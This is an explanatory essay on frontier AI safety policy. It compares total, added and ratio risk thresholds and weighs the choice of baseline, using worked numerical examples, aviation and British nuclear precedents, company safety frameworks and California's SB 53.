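# Absolute and relative risk thresholds in frontier AI safety policy, and the choice of baseline

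## Total risk, added risk and risk ratios

A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk a company or regulator will accept from an activity. In AI policy, the debate about these limits concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and very large harms, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A threshold can limit the total probability of a harm, the amount by which a new model raises that probability, or the ratio of the probability with the model to the probability without it. The last two require a baseline, a state of the world to compare with, and AI companies have used several. The same model can exceed one of these limits while staying well below another.

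### Safety policies and their thresholds

Companies publish most of their thresholds in frontier AI safety policies. In these policies, a developer sets out how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do about the dangerous ones: add safeguards, restrict access, or stop. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve published policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The practice was voluntary at first but is now partly a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, and OpenAI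 wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Most policies follow an if-then pattern. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes it in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The developer checks whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm if the company released it without further safeguards. If so, the developer adds safeguards, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It then judges whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, is low enough for release or further training.

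The trigger in that pattern is a capability threshold, a specified level of model ability. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collect examples from older industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues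 imagine a rule that would cap, in percentage points, any increase in the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage.

The risk from a model depends not only on its capabilities but also on how many people want to do harm, their skill and access to the model, and society's readiness to defend itself. Risk can therefore rise or fall while the model's capabilities stay the same. Companies still rely mainly on capability thresholds, because testing what a model can do is far easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe with little or no track record. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds the most commonly used type and describes them as a compromise between risk thresholds and limits on the computing power used in training. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company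 define a risk threshold, use it to work out which capabilities would make a model exceed it, and then base decisions mostly on those capabilities. A company that does this would have to decide how to measure risk before testing any model, even if its policy contains no percentages.

### Three measures of one risk

Take one kind of harm and one period, for instance the chance in a given year of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Write R0 for the probability of that harm in the baseline world, and R1 for its probability once the new model is in use. Three measures follow:

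- Total risk is R1, the probability of the harm from all causes in view.
- Added risk is R1 − R0, in percentage points.
- The risk ratio is R1/R0.

Where the possible harms differ in size, the subtraction also works for expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. R0 and any one of the three measures determine the other two, since R1 = R0 + added risk, and the risk ratio = 1 + added risk/R0. Most of the disagreement comes from the second formula, because a given amount of added risk produces a huge ratio when the baseline is tiny and a ratio barely above 1 when the baseline is large. If R0 is zero, total risk and added risk are equal and the ratio is undefined. Crashes per flight-hour are an example, because there can be no crash without a flight.

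These numbers can be interpreted only once someone specifies which harms count and over what period. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with American rocket launches. Regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The stated limit more than tripled, but the total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million. For AI, they suggest that a period of twelve months might suit the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so its harm would fall outside that period.

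R1 also depends on whether the estimate takes safeguards into account. Developers can use an estimate without safeguards to judge how much protection the model needs. An estimate with safeguards in place gives the residual risk, which would normally be the basis for a decision to release. A ceiling of 0.1 percentage points is much harder to meet without safeguards than with them.

Suppose a regulator adopts three limits for any single hazard: a total risk of 0.5% a year, an added risk of 0.1 percentage points, and a risk ratio of 2. A developer wants to release a model that affects two equally severe hazards, and everyone agrees on the risk estimates.

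| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, R0 | 0.01% | 2% |
| Risk with the model, R1 | 0.05% | 2.4% |
| Total risk (limit 0.5%) | 0.05%: within | 2.4%: over |
| Added risk (limit 0.1 points) | 0.04 points: within | 0.4 points: over |
| Risk ratio (limit 2) | 5: over | 1.2: within |

Hazard A exceeds only the ratio limit. The model makes the event five times as likely, but the baseline is so low that this adds four events in 10,000 years. Hazard B exceeds the limits on total and added risk but stays well within the ratio limit, even though the model adds forty events in 10,000 years, ten times as many as for Hazard A. A regulator using only the ratio limit would stop the model because of Hazard A and would not object to Hazard B.

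Hazard B's baseline was already four times the total limit before any model existed. A developer whose model added nothing to Hazard B would still be over the limit, and could comply only if the model cut the existing risk by three quarters. A breach of a total limit is therefore not evidence that the model did any harm, and the regulator has to look at R0 to find out whether it did.

The split between the two hazards does not depend on carefully chosen numbers. An added limit of D and a ratio limit of k allow the same increase in risk at exactly one baseline, D/(k − 1), which here is 0.1%. Below that baseline the ratio limit is stricter, and above it the added limit is. Once the baseline passes 0.4%, the total limit becomes the strictest because it allows less than 0.1 points of added risk, and at a baseline of 0.5% it allows none. A regulator who picks one measure therefore also decides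 whether rare or common hazards get the closest attention.

Koessler and colleagues argue against ratios by pointing out that a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks. If, hypothetically, heart attacks killed 100,000 people a year and sharks killed ten, the increases would be 5,000 deaths and half a death. They conclude that a threshold should express any increase in risk "in absolute, not relative, terms", meaning as a difference rather than a proportion. That seems right if the purpose of the threshold is to limit how many people come to harm.

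Ratios have nonetheless appeared in AI policy. In *Responsible Scaling*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) identified a tentative threshold of this kind in Anthropic's original policy. A model would reach Anthropic's fourth safety level when the risk of AI misuse in some domain, such as biosecurity, equalled the risk of misuse without AI. If the AI risk is added to the existing risk, the risk ratio is 2. They cite research that puts the baseline risk of a catastrophic biological event at around one in 100 a year, so a model could add almost one percentage point to the annual risk before it reached the threshold. In the survey of other industries they use, the loosest limit for events with 1,000 or more deaths was one in 10,000 a year.

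### Which baseline

The choice of measure leaves open what R0 refers to. Developers and evaluators have compared new models with at least six things:

- No AI: METR quotes a Google DeepMind threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction that counts harm additional to a "baseline without generative AI".
- The AI of 2023: Anthropic asks whether a model could stand in for scarce weapons specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
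- The developer's previous model: the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes tests that set a new model beside models the developer has already evaluated.
- Public open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Microsoft considers what its model adds to available tools and information, these models included.
- Rivals' models: Meta looks for "net new" outcomes, ones that people could not already achieve with existing tools, other companies' frontier models among them.
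- Human experts: evaluators compare a model's performance on a task with that of people, a practice that Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want to see done with more rigour.

Not all of these give a value for R0 directly. A comparison with experts or with last year's model usually produces test scores, and the evaluator still has to infer a difference in the probability of harm from the difference in scores. A study of uplift can help with this step by measuring how much access to a model improves people's performance at a harmful task, compared with a control group. But a large uplift does not necessarily mean a large increase in risk. A model might double the share of novices who complete a laboratory task and still change the annual probability of an attack very little, if very few would-be attackers are novices with access to a laboratory.

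A world without AI, or with only the AI of 2023, is a fixed baseline. Baselines that include the latest open-weight models, rivals' models or the developer's own last release change as new models are released. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, make a similar distinction between a "pre-AI" baseline, in which they include the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline, which contains the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied. They worry that many small increases in risk can add up when the baseline moves.

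The choice of measure is separate from the choice of baseline. A regulator could limit added risk relative to a world with only the AI of 2023, or the risk ratio relative to a world with rivals' models on the market, or use any other pairing. In the Hazard B example, suppose the 2% is the risk in a world with no AI, and rivals' models had raised it to 2.35% before the new model raised it to 2.4%. Added risk is then 0.4 percentage points relative to the world without AI, which exceeds the 0.1-point limit, but 0.05 points relative to the world with rivals' models, which is within the limit. Total risk is 2.4% in both cases because it needs no baseline, although it still depends on what everyone else has released.

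The two choices are easy to mistake for one. A limit on added risk over the AI of 2023 is both static and marginal, but it has no obvious place in the pair of options the Frontier Model Forum describes. The Forum presents developers as choosing between "static historical standards", which stay as they were in some year such as 2023, and "marginal risk assessments", which measure what a model adds to what is already possible.

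Capability thresholds contain both choices as well, often with one of them left vague. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a biological and chemical threshold for models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The baseline there is exact and the amount is not. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) the concern is with models that significantly enable non-experts "as compared to other baseline resources", which pins down neither. Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research is much more precise on both. One of the two ways to reach it is for AI progress to run at double the rate that the company would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such help. Even "double"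 needed a footnote. If a normal year multiplies effective scale by nine, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81 and not by 18, because it packs two years of growth into one. (This is a ratio of speeds, and how much risk the extra speed brings is a further question.)

### What "absolute" and "relative" mean

Writers on AI risk use "absolute" in two incompatible senses. In one, it refers to added risk. Koessler and colleagues use "absolute increase" to mean a difference in percentage points, as opposed to a proportional rise. Anderson-Samways and colleagues use the word the same way when they ask for thresholds in terms of absolute risk above a baseline, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI.

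*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) uses "absolute risk" for the total amount of risk and "marginal risk" for the difference from a baseline. Anthropic's usage is also closer to the total when it writes that its earlier policy committed it to bring its models' "absolute risk levels" down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, though it means the risk from its own models and not from all causes. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI co-wrote both the 2024 paper, where "absolute" means a difference, and the 2025 brief, where it means the total.

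"Relative" is also ambiguous. It can mean a ratio, as it does when Koessler and colleagues reject it, or just a comparison between two things. Williams and colleagues note that "relative risk" allows useful comparisons when nobody knows the absolute probabilities, but in context they mean marginal risk in general, without implying a ratio. "Marginal risk" usually refers to added risk, but authors often leave out the baseline. Two developers can therefore both report a small marginal risk when one is comparing with 2023 and the other with last month's releases.

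For existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on the increase in risk. But they call for "absolute" thresholds, and a reader who learned the word from Williams and colleagues will take this to mean a cap on total risk.

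## The case for limiting total risk

Advocates of a limit on total risk reason from the position of the people exposed to it, who bear all of the danger, whoever causes it. Someone who dies in an epidemic is no better off because several companies each contributed only a little to the outbreak. In these advocates' view, a developer cannot excuse the danger from its own models by pointing out that other developers are reckless too.

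Virus research offers an analogy. Suppose a laboratory makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and its security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The director then learns of another laboratory with equally poor security. Hardly anyone would say that the second laboratory makes the first acceptable, and a regulator who knew about both would have more reason to act.

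The laboratory analogy is a stronger objection to limits on risk ratios than to limits on added risk. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and with two, the chance that at least one does so is 21.4%. The second laboratory therefore adds 10 percentage points, almost as much as it would add on its own. A limit on added risk would stop it, as would a limit on total risk. A risk ratio limit of 2 would allow it, because 21.4% is only 1.9 times 11.4%.

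Added risk becomes misleading when the risks are large enough to overlap. Suppose five developers each have an independent 30% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe over a decade. The total risk is 83%. If any one of them stopped, it would fall only to 76%, so each can truthfully report that it adds 7 points to the risk from the other four. The five reports sum to 36 points, and no developer reports the remaining 47. Developers who use similar technology may also fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, where all five systems fail together or not at all, the total is 30% and each developer adds nothing.

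This is the best argument for looking at the total risk, but its strength depends on the size of the risk. At yearly probabilities of a few in 100,000, overlap is so small that the developers' separate contributions add up almost exactly to the total.

### How to build a total limit

A regulator first has to choose which harm to limit. *Telling the boiling frog what he needs to know* (Sharpe, 2019) argues that climate policy should likewise start with the outcome people most want to avoid, then estimate how likely it is over time. Rules on buildings, insurers and workplaces already set maximum probabilities for collapse, insolvency and the death of a worker. Sharpe observes that these probabilities are arbitrary but the outcomes are not, because nothing worse can happen to the building, the firm or the worker. An AI catastrophe has no such worst outcome short of human extinction, so defining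 the harm as, for example, 1,000 deaths is also partly arbitrary.

The regulator then sets a tolerated probability per year. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written mostly at the research organisation SaferAI, call this a risk tolerance and define it as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems. They would eventually like to express it as probability multiplied by severity. Until that is feasible, they would accept a numerical probability for a scenario described in words, and their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. (As a proposal for a real limit, that would be extremely loose.)

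The tolerance then has to be divided. Campos and colleagues treat it as a budget of risk that developers may allocate among different threats. A company that concentrates on coding ability, for example, might allocate a larger share to cyberattacks. A limit for society as a whole also has to be divided among companies, which is harder because they compete with one another.

Finally, each developer turns its share into things it can measure. Campos and colleagues pair a threshold for danger, usually a capability score, with a threshold for the effectiveness of safeguards. The risk tolerance and the capability together determine the minimum level of safeguards. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must have a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. A developer that cannot reach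 the required level of safeguards must pause development until it can. Experts would estimate how scores relate to harm, for instance by judging which task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede that this relationship is difficult to establish with current methods.

### A budget for five developers

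Suppose a regulator decides that the yearly chance of AI systems causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must not exceed 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. It allots 40 of the 100 to biological attacks, 20 to cyberattacks and 20 to AI systems that escape human control, and keeps 20 in reserve for dangers that nobody has listed. Five developers get equal shares of each allotment, so each may contribute 8 in 100,000 to biological risk.

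The regulator can add the shares together, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, even when the risks are correlated. Five developers who each stay within 8 therefore cannot exceed 40 in total. Attacks that require models from two developers are harder to assign, because neither model would have been enough alone, but the regulator would still have to count that risk against some developer's budget.

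Suppose experts estimate that each developer's model, without safeguards, would create a biological risk of 80 in 100,000 a year. If risk falls in proportion to the share of dangerous attempts that the safeguards stop, they have to stop 90% of attempts to reduce the risk to 8 in 100,000. If a more capable successor would create a risk of 400 in 100,000 without safeguards, its safeguards would have to stop 98%.

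| Biological risk, limit 40 in 100,000 a year | Risk per developer | Total | Attempts that safeguards stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers keep to their shares | 8 | 40 | 90% |
| A sixth enters with a share of 8 | 8 | 48 | 90% |
| Six developers divide the same 40 | 6.7 | 40 | 91.7% |
| One of the five overspends | 24 for one, 8 for four | 56 | 70% for one, 90% for four |
| The other four make up for it | 24 for one, 4 for four | 40 | 70% for one, 95% for four |

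When the sixth developer gets a share of 8, the total exceeds the limit even though every company has stayed within its own. Dividing the 40 among six companies solves this, but it requires the first five to improve their safeguards although their models have not changed. The regulator could instead draw on the reserve of 20. A full share across all three hazards would use 16 of it, and the 4 left would be very little for unlisted dangers and too little for a seventh developer.

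It is worse when a developer exceeds its share of the risk budget. The four careful developers can then bring the total back to 40 only by halving their own risk, so they have to make up for a rival's negligence. If two of the five ran at 24, the total would be 48 even if the other three shut down. A risk budget therefore needs somebody who can measure each developer's risk and stop any developer that exceeds its share.

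### Precedents in aviation and British safety regulation

Aviation regulators have divided a total in much the same way. They wanted serious accidents caused by an aircraft's systems to occur no more than once in ten million flight-hours. But nobody could check a design against that target until engineers had analysed all the systems together. The regulators therefore assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. They gave each an equal share of the target, which is the limit of one in a billion flight-hours.

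The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), still applies that share to each catastrophic failure condition in its *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Campos and colleagues present one in a billion as the FAA's limit on the frequency of catastrophic accidents, which makes the standard look about a hundred times stricter than it is.

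The FAA describes a calculation that meets the numerical target as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies. It also requires that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe. An equivalent rule for AI might require that a user who gets past a model's refusals still faces another barrier.

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, considers the risk to the individual. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* classifies risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. For a member of the public, the boundaries between these categories are the nuclear limits of one in 10,000 and one in a million a year. HSE published the first version of its document on tolerable nuclear risk in 1988 because it believed the public should have an accurate account of major industrial risks and how industry controls them.

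A limit on individual risk is poorly suited to the largest AI risks. A one-in-10,000 chance of human extinction exposes each person to the same risk of death as a plant that puts only its neighbours at one-in-10,000 risk, but the possible loss is vastly greater. HSE itself gives more weight to hazards that could affect future generations or cause severe harm in a built-up area. It also demands stricter controls as uncertainty grows, and warns that decisions based only on numerical estimates can fail to provide adequate safety.

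Both precedents show that a regulator can state a tolerable probability for a deadly event and require companies to design for it. They give less support to a cap on the total risk to society. The aviation target is a rate, so if airlines fly twice as many hours, the expected number of accidents doubles even though every aircraft still complies. According to Koessler and colleagues, the British nuclear limit applies to each plant, so a person exposed to two plants could face twice the risk. An aircraft manufacturer also controls all 100 shares of its risk budget, whereas an AI developer controls only its own share of the total.

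### What company policies state

AI companies have mostly described the harms they want to prevent without saying what likelihood of those harms they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Only Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) scored above 10% on setting a risk tolerance.

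None of the twelve stated a risk tolerance that combined probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not give an acceptable probability. xAI's severity figures are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. Google DeepMind says it attaches no risk acceptance criteria to its exploratory thresholds for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Stelling and colleagues also found no company that documented how it chose a tolerance, and none with a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

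These scores have limitations. The researchers did the work at SaferAI and took their criteria from its own proposal, so a company that manages risk in another way would score badly. SaferAI had also helped to write the policy of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The version of Anthropic's policy they scored predates its 2026 rewrite. But the finding about probabilities does not depend on the weights, because a reader can check whether a policy includes a probability.

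*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* had reached a similar conclusion about five policies published between December 2023 and March 2025. It found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or how it planned to estimate that risk. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who wrote the paper, are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but were writing for themselves. They want each developer to publish its estimates of the total risk it is creating and the reliability of its safeguards, along with the residual risk it will accept and the reasoning behind each number.

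Collman and colleagues' main complaint is that companies list dangers instead of estimating the total risk. A list covers only the dangers a company has thought of, and it may not include all of those. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that ignorance is no reason to leave a danger out, and that Anthropic could justify the omission only by showing that the risk was below some stated figure. A limit on total risk requires companies to account for unlisted dangers, because these count toward the total whether or not anyone has studied them.

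Collman and colleagues also suspect that companies avoid such estimates because honest ones would look reckless. They offer little direct evidence of motive, and they consider an extinction-level disaster very likely. There are more ordinary reasons to leave out a number. The estimates are highly uncertain, and California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. These reasons explain the omission, but they don't make it any easier for outsiders to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

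### Authority, control and existing risk

A risk budget needs someone with the authority to divide it. Campos and colleagues would give this job to regulators acting through a democratic process, and ask developers to set and document their own tolerances in the meantime. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that society accepts risk from all the companies collectively. They call the choice of acceptable risk levels a political question that governments have so far left to the companies.

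The interim arrangement has a serious gap. If each of the five developers in the example adopted 100 in 100,000 as its own tolerance, the total could reach 500 even if every company kept its word. Giving each developer an equal share of the total limit would prevent that but may be unfair or wasteful, since one developer's models may do far more good than another's. Caputo and colleagues think benefits should count, but say nobody can yet measure them well enough to compare them with risks. An imperfect division would still be better than none, as aviation's division of risk among an arbitrary 100 failures suggests, provided that a public authority could enforce it.

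The objection that no developer controls the total is correct, and it limits what anyone can reasonably ask of a company. A developer can answer for its own 8 in 100,000 but not for a rival's 24. Governments have to take responsibility for the total, and they can restrain the rival or reduce the danger in other ways, such as detecting outbreaks sooner. Whether a company should keep to its share when rivals ignore theirs is a separate question. Anthropic has described its earlier policy as an absolute commitment, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the May 2025 version said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

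Existing risk is the hardest problem for a total limit. Suppose the limit on risk from biological attacks is 40 units, and models already in use account for 45. A new model that adds 1 would be illegal, while the models responsible for the 45 would stay in use. Defenders of the limit can reply that a breach should also lead to action on the old models, and that the new model could still be allowed if it replaced a more dangerous one and so lowered the total. Neither reply helps much if the excess comes from models whose weights are already public, because nobody can withdraw them.

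The problem would be worse if the limit also covered attacks that involve no AI, as the total limit did for Hazard B. The five-developer budget avoids this by counting only harm that AI systems cause, but measuring that harm requires a baseline. The yearly risk caused by AI is the risk in the world as it is minus the risk in a world without AI. The budget therefore limits the risk that all developers together add to a fixed baseline.

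## The case for limiting added risk over a fixed baseline

Criminals break into hospital computers without help from AI, and terrorists tried to make biological weapons long before language models existed. A developer did not create these dangers and cannot remove them, but it can control how much its own model adds to them. Where AI worsens an existing hazard, Koessler and colleagues would therefore usually limit the increase and leave the total risk to others.

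They say little in defense of this preference, but it fits their view that a threshold should count a harm only if the model caused it. To decide that, they borrow the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred but for the model. Added risk applies the same test to probabilities. An attack that would have happened anyway is part of both R1 and R0, so subtracting R0 from R1 removes it. They suggest that regulators might narrow the test to direct effects, which would include harm by malicious users but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic used a similar test in its first policy, in 2023, which defined a catastrophe as devastation, on the scale of thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it.

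An AI system that escapes human control creates a risk that did not exist before, so R0 is zero and it makes no difference whether a regulator limits the increase or the total. For attacks by people, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a scenario in which the attackers don't use language models, drawing on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. According to the paper, there is no such baseline for loss of control.

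The increase in risk over a baseline equals the total risk only if the baseline is set before the hazard existed. Suppose rivals' models already create a 1% chance of a disaster through loss of control, and a new model raises it to 1.2%. The increase over the present world is 0.2 percentage points, although AI creates the entire 1.2% risk.

### Why freeze the baseline

Koessler and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open, including whether it should cover current AI systems and, if so, whether a company's own earlier systems count or only its competitors'. But they warn that if companies count the systems they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. This warning favours a fixed baseline.

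If the baseline includes rivals' models, the same limit on added risk can permit different levels of total risk, depending on what developers expect each other to do. Suppose two developers have finished similar models and the limit is 0.1 percentage points. Either model alone would raise the yearly risk of an attack from 2% to 2.4%, but both together would raise it only to 2.45%, because most attackers need only one. If each developer expects the other to release, each starts from 2.4%, calculates that its own model adds 0.05 points, and releases, so the risk rises to 2.45%. If each expects the other to hold back, each starts from 2%, calculates an increase of 0.4 points, and holds back, so the risk stays at 2%. With a baseline that excludes rivals' models, each developer calculates an increase of 0.4 points whatever it expects its rival to do, and has to add safeguards before release.

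In that calculation, each developer compares a world with only its own model to a world with no models. A fixed baseline also allows the comparison in the Hazard B example, between a world with all current models and a world with none. That comparison measures how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, but using it to limit one developer would be unfair, because the risk from other developers' models could put even a harmless model over the limit.

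The one-model comparison also counts overlapping risks in full. The five developers who each had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe could each report adding only 7 points to the risk from the others. Compared with a world that has none of the five, each adds 30 points. Those reports sum to 150 points when the true total is 83, but overcounting is safer than undercounting. The comparison misses attacks that require two companies' models together. It also doesn't cap the total, so ten developers who each add just under 0.1 points could add almost a full point between them.

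Freezing the baseline also stops a company from choosing it after seeing the test results. Koessler and colleagues argue for setting thresholds in advance because companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. They also point out that defining a threshold for an existing hazard requires first estimating its baseline. A company that can switch baselines later keeps much of the freedom the threshold was supposed to remove. If its model looks dangerous compared with a world without AI, it can compare the model with a rival's latest release instead.

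A shared fixed baseline would also make different companies' reports comparable. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast frontier AI with mature safety-critical industries, most of which judge risk against a stable baseline. They warn that AI developers' inconsistent and shifting comparisons may foster a false sense of safety.

A moving baseline can work well when new systems replace old ones, as new trains usually do. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If operators follow that rule, the standard stays the same or gets stricter. But a new AI model usually joins those already in use, so its risk adds to theirs and small increases can accumulate. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which nobody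 can withdraw. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad policy to justify each open release by comparison with the previous one.

### Anthropic's baseline in 2023 and 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, included a rule against following rivals. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter safeguards at each level. A model could reach the third level by substantially increasing the risk of deliberately caused catastrophe, compared with the risk from existing resources such as search engines and textbooks.

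In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that a model might later drop to a lower level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became more widely available. But it wrote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", the assessment of available information "should not include the effects of other companies' language models". It added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own.

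The footnote therefore fixed only the AI in the baseline, while defences, libraries and websites could change. Elsewhere in the document, the company described the baseline as "today's" level of risk, which would fix everything as it was in September 2023. The two descriptions meant much the same thing at the time, but they diverge a little more every year.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, keeps part of the idea. In its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still asks whether a model could replace the specialists a team would otherwise need. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with only the best AI models "as of 2023".

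This baseline includes some language models, which the original rule excluded. The difference is probably small, because in 2023 the company judged that Claude 2 and similar models did not yet appear to present significant risks of catastrophe. But the baseline date is only an example, and it applies to one threshold. The neighbouring threshold, for help with weapons that are not novel, has no stated baseline.

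### California's exclusion for public information

California's Senate Bill 53 uses a similar baseline. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk that a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of dozens of people or to $1 billion in damage, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The legal text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes, among other risks, those from information that a frontier model outputs if the public can already get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model".

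The phrase "foundation model" covers more than frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a frontier model under the law is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Under the exclusion, a developer cannot discount dangerous information on the grounds that a smaller, older or open-weight foundation model already provides it. The implied baseline is all public information from sources other than foundation models, such as websites, scientific papers and textbooks. That is stricter than a baseline that includes the best models of 2023.

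The exclusion has no cutoff date, though. If a journal publishes a dangerous method in 2028, a model that repeats the method afterwards will not create a catastrophic risk in the law's sense. The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not apply to a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself. Nor does it set a figure for how much added risk is too much, which the law leaves to developers' own frameworks.

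Read literally, the exclusion would apply if someone copied a model's dangerous answer onto a public website, because the information would then be available from a source that is not a foundation model. A court might well reject that reading, but Anthropic left less room for it in 2023 by excluding the "effects" of other companies' models as well as the models themselves.

### Reporting more than one baseline

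Most developers have been less explicit about what they compare their models with. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen separate the two baselines and recommend that developers say which one they use, publish more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer could follow these recommendations without basing its decisions on the pre-AI baseline.

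A developer could do more than is asked and report the risk against both baselines. In the Hazard B example, the added risk is 0.4 points over the fixed baseline and 0.05 over the post-AI one. The difference shows that existing models had already added 0.35 points, which readers could not work out from the post-AI figure alone. The recommendation to prepare for excessive aggregate risk depends on knowing that number, at least roughly.

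### Objections to a fixed baseline

Risk changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Laboratory equipment gets cheaper, vaccines improve, and wars give people new motives for attacks. If a developer subtracts the risk in 2023 from the risk today, the result combines the effects of all these changes with the effect of its model. Here are two invented cases, again with a limit of 0.1 percentage points.

| | Equipment gets cheaper | Vaccines improve |
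|---|---|---|
| Risk in 2023 | 1% | 1% |
| Risk today with only the AI of 2023 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Risk today with the new model | 1.35% | 0.9% |
| Increase over the world of 2023 | 0.35 points: over | −0.1 points: within |
| Increase over today's world with the AI of 2023 | 0.05 points: within | 0.3 points: over |

A developer that used the world of 2023 as its baseline would have to hold back a nearly harmless model because equipment had become cheaper. It could release another model that makes an attack 50% more likely, because better vaccines had offset the increase. This is a good objection to freezing the whole world, but it does not apply to a baseline that freezes only the AI and lets everything else change, as Anthropic's original footnote did.

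A fixed baseline is hard to measure because nobody can observe today's world with only the AI of 2023. Researchers can use historical attack rates up to about that year, but for later years they have to estimate what would have happened without newer AI. This becomes harder as AI affects more of ordinary life. If a company uses AI to design a vaccine in 2027, for example, someone has to decide whether the vaccine belongs in the baseline.

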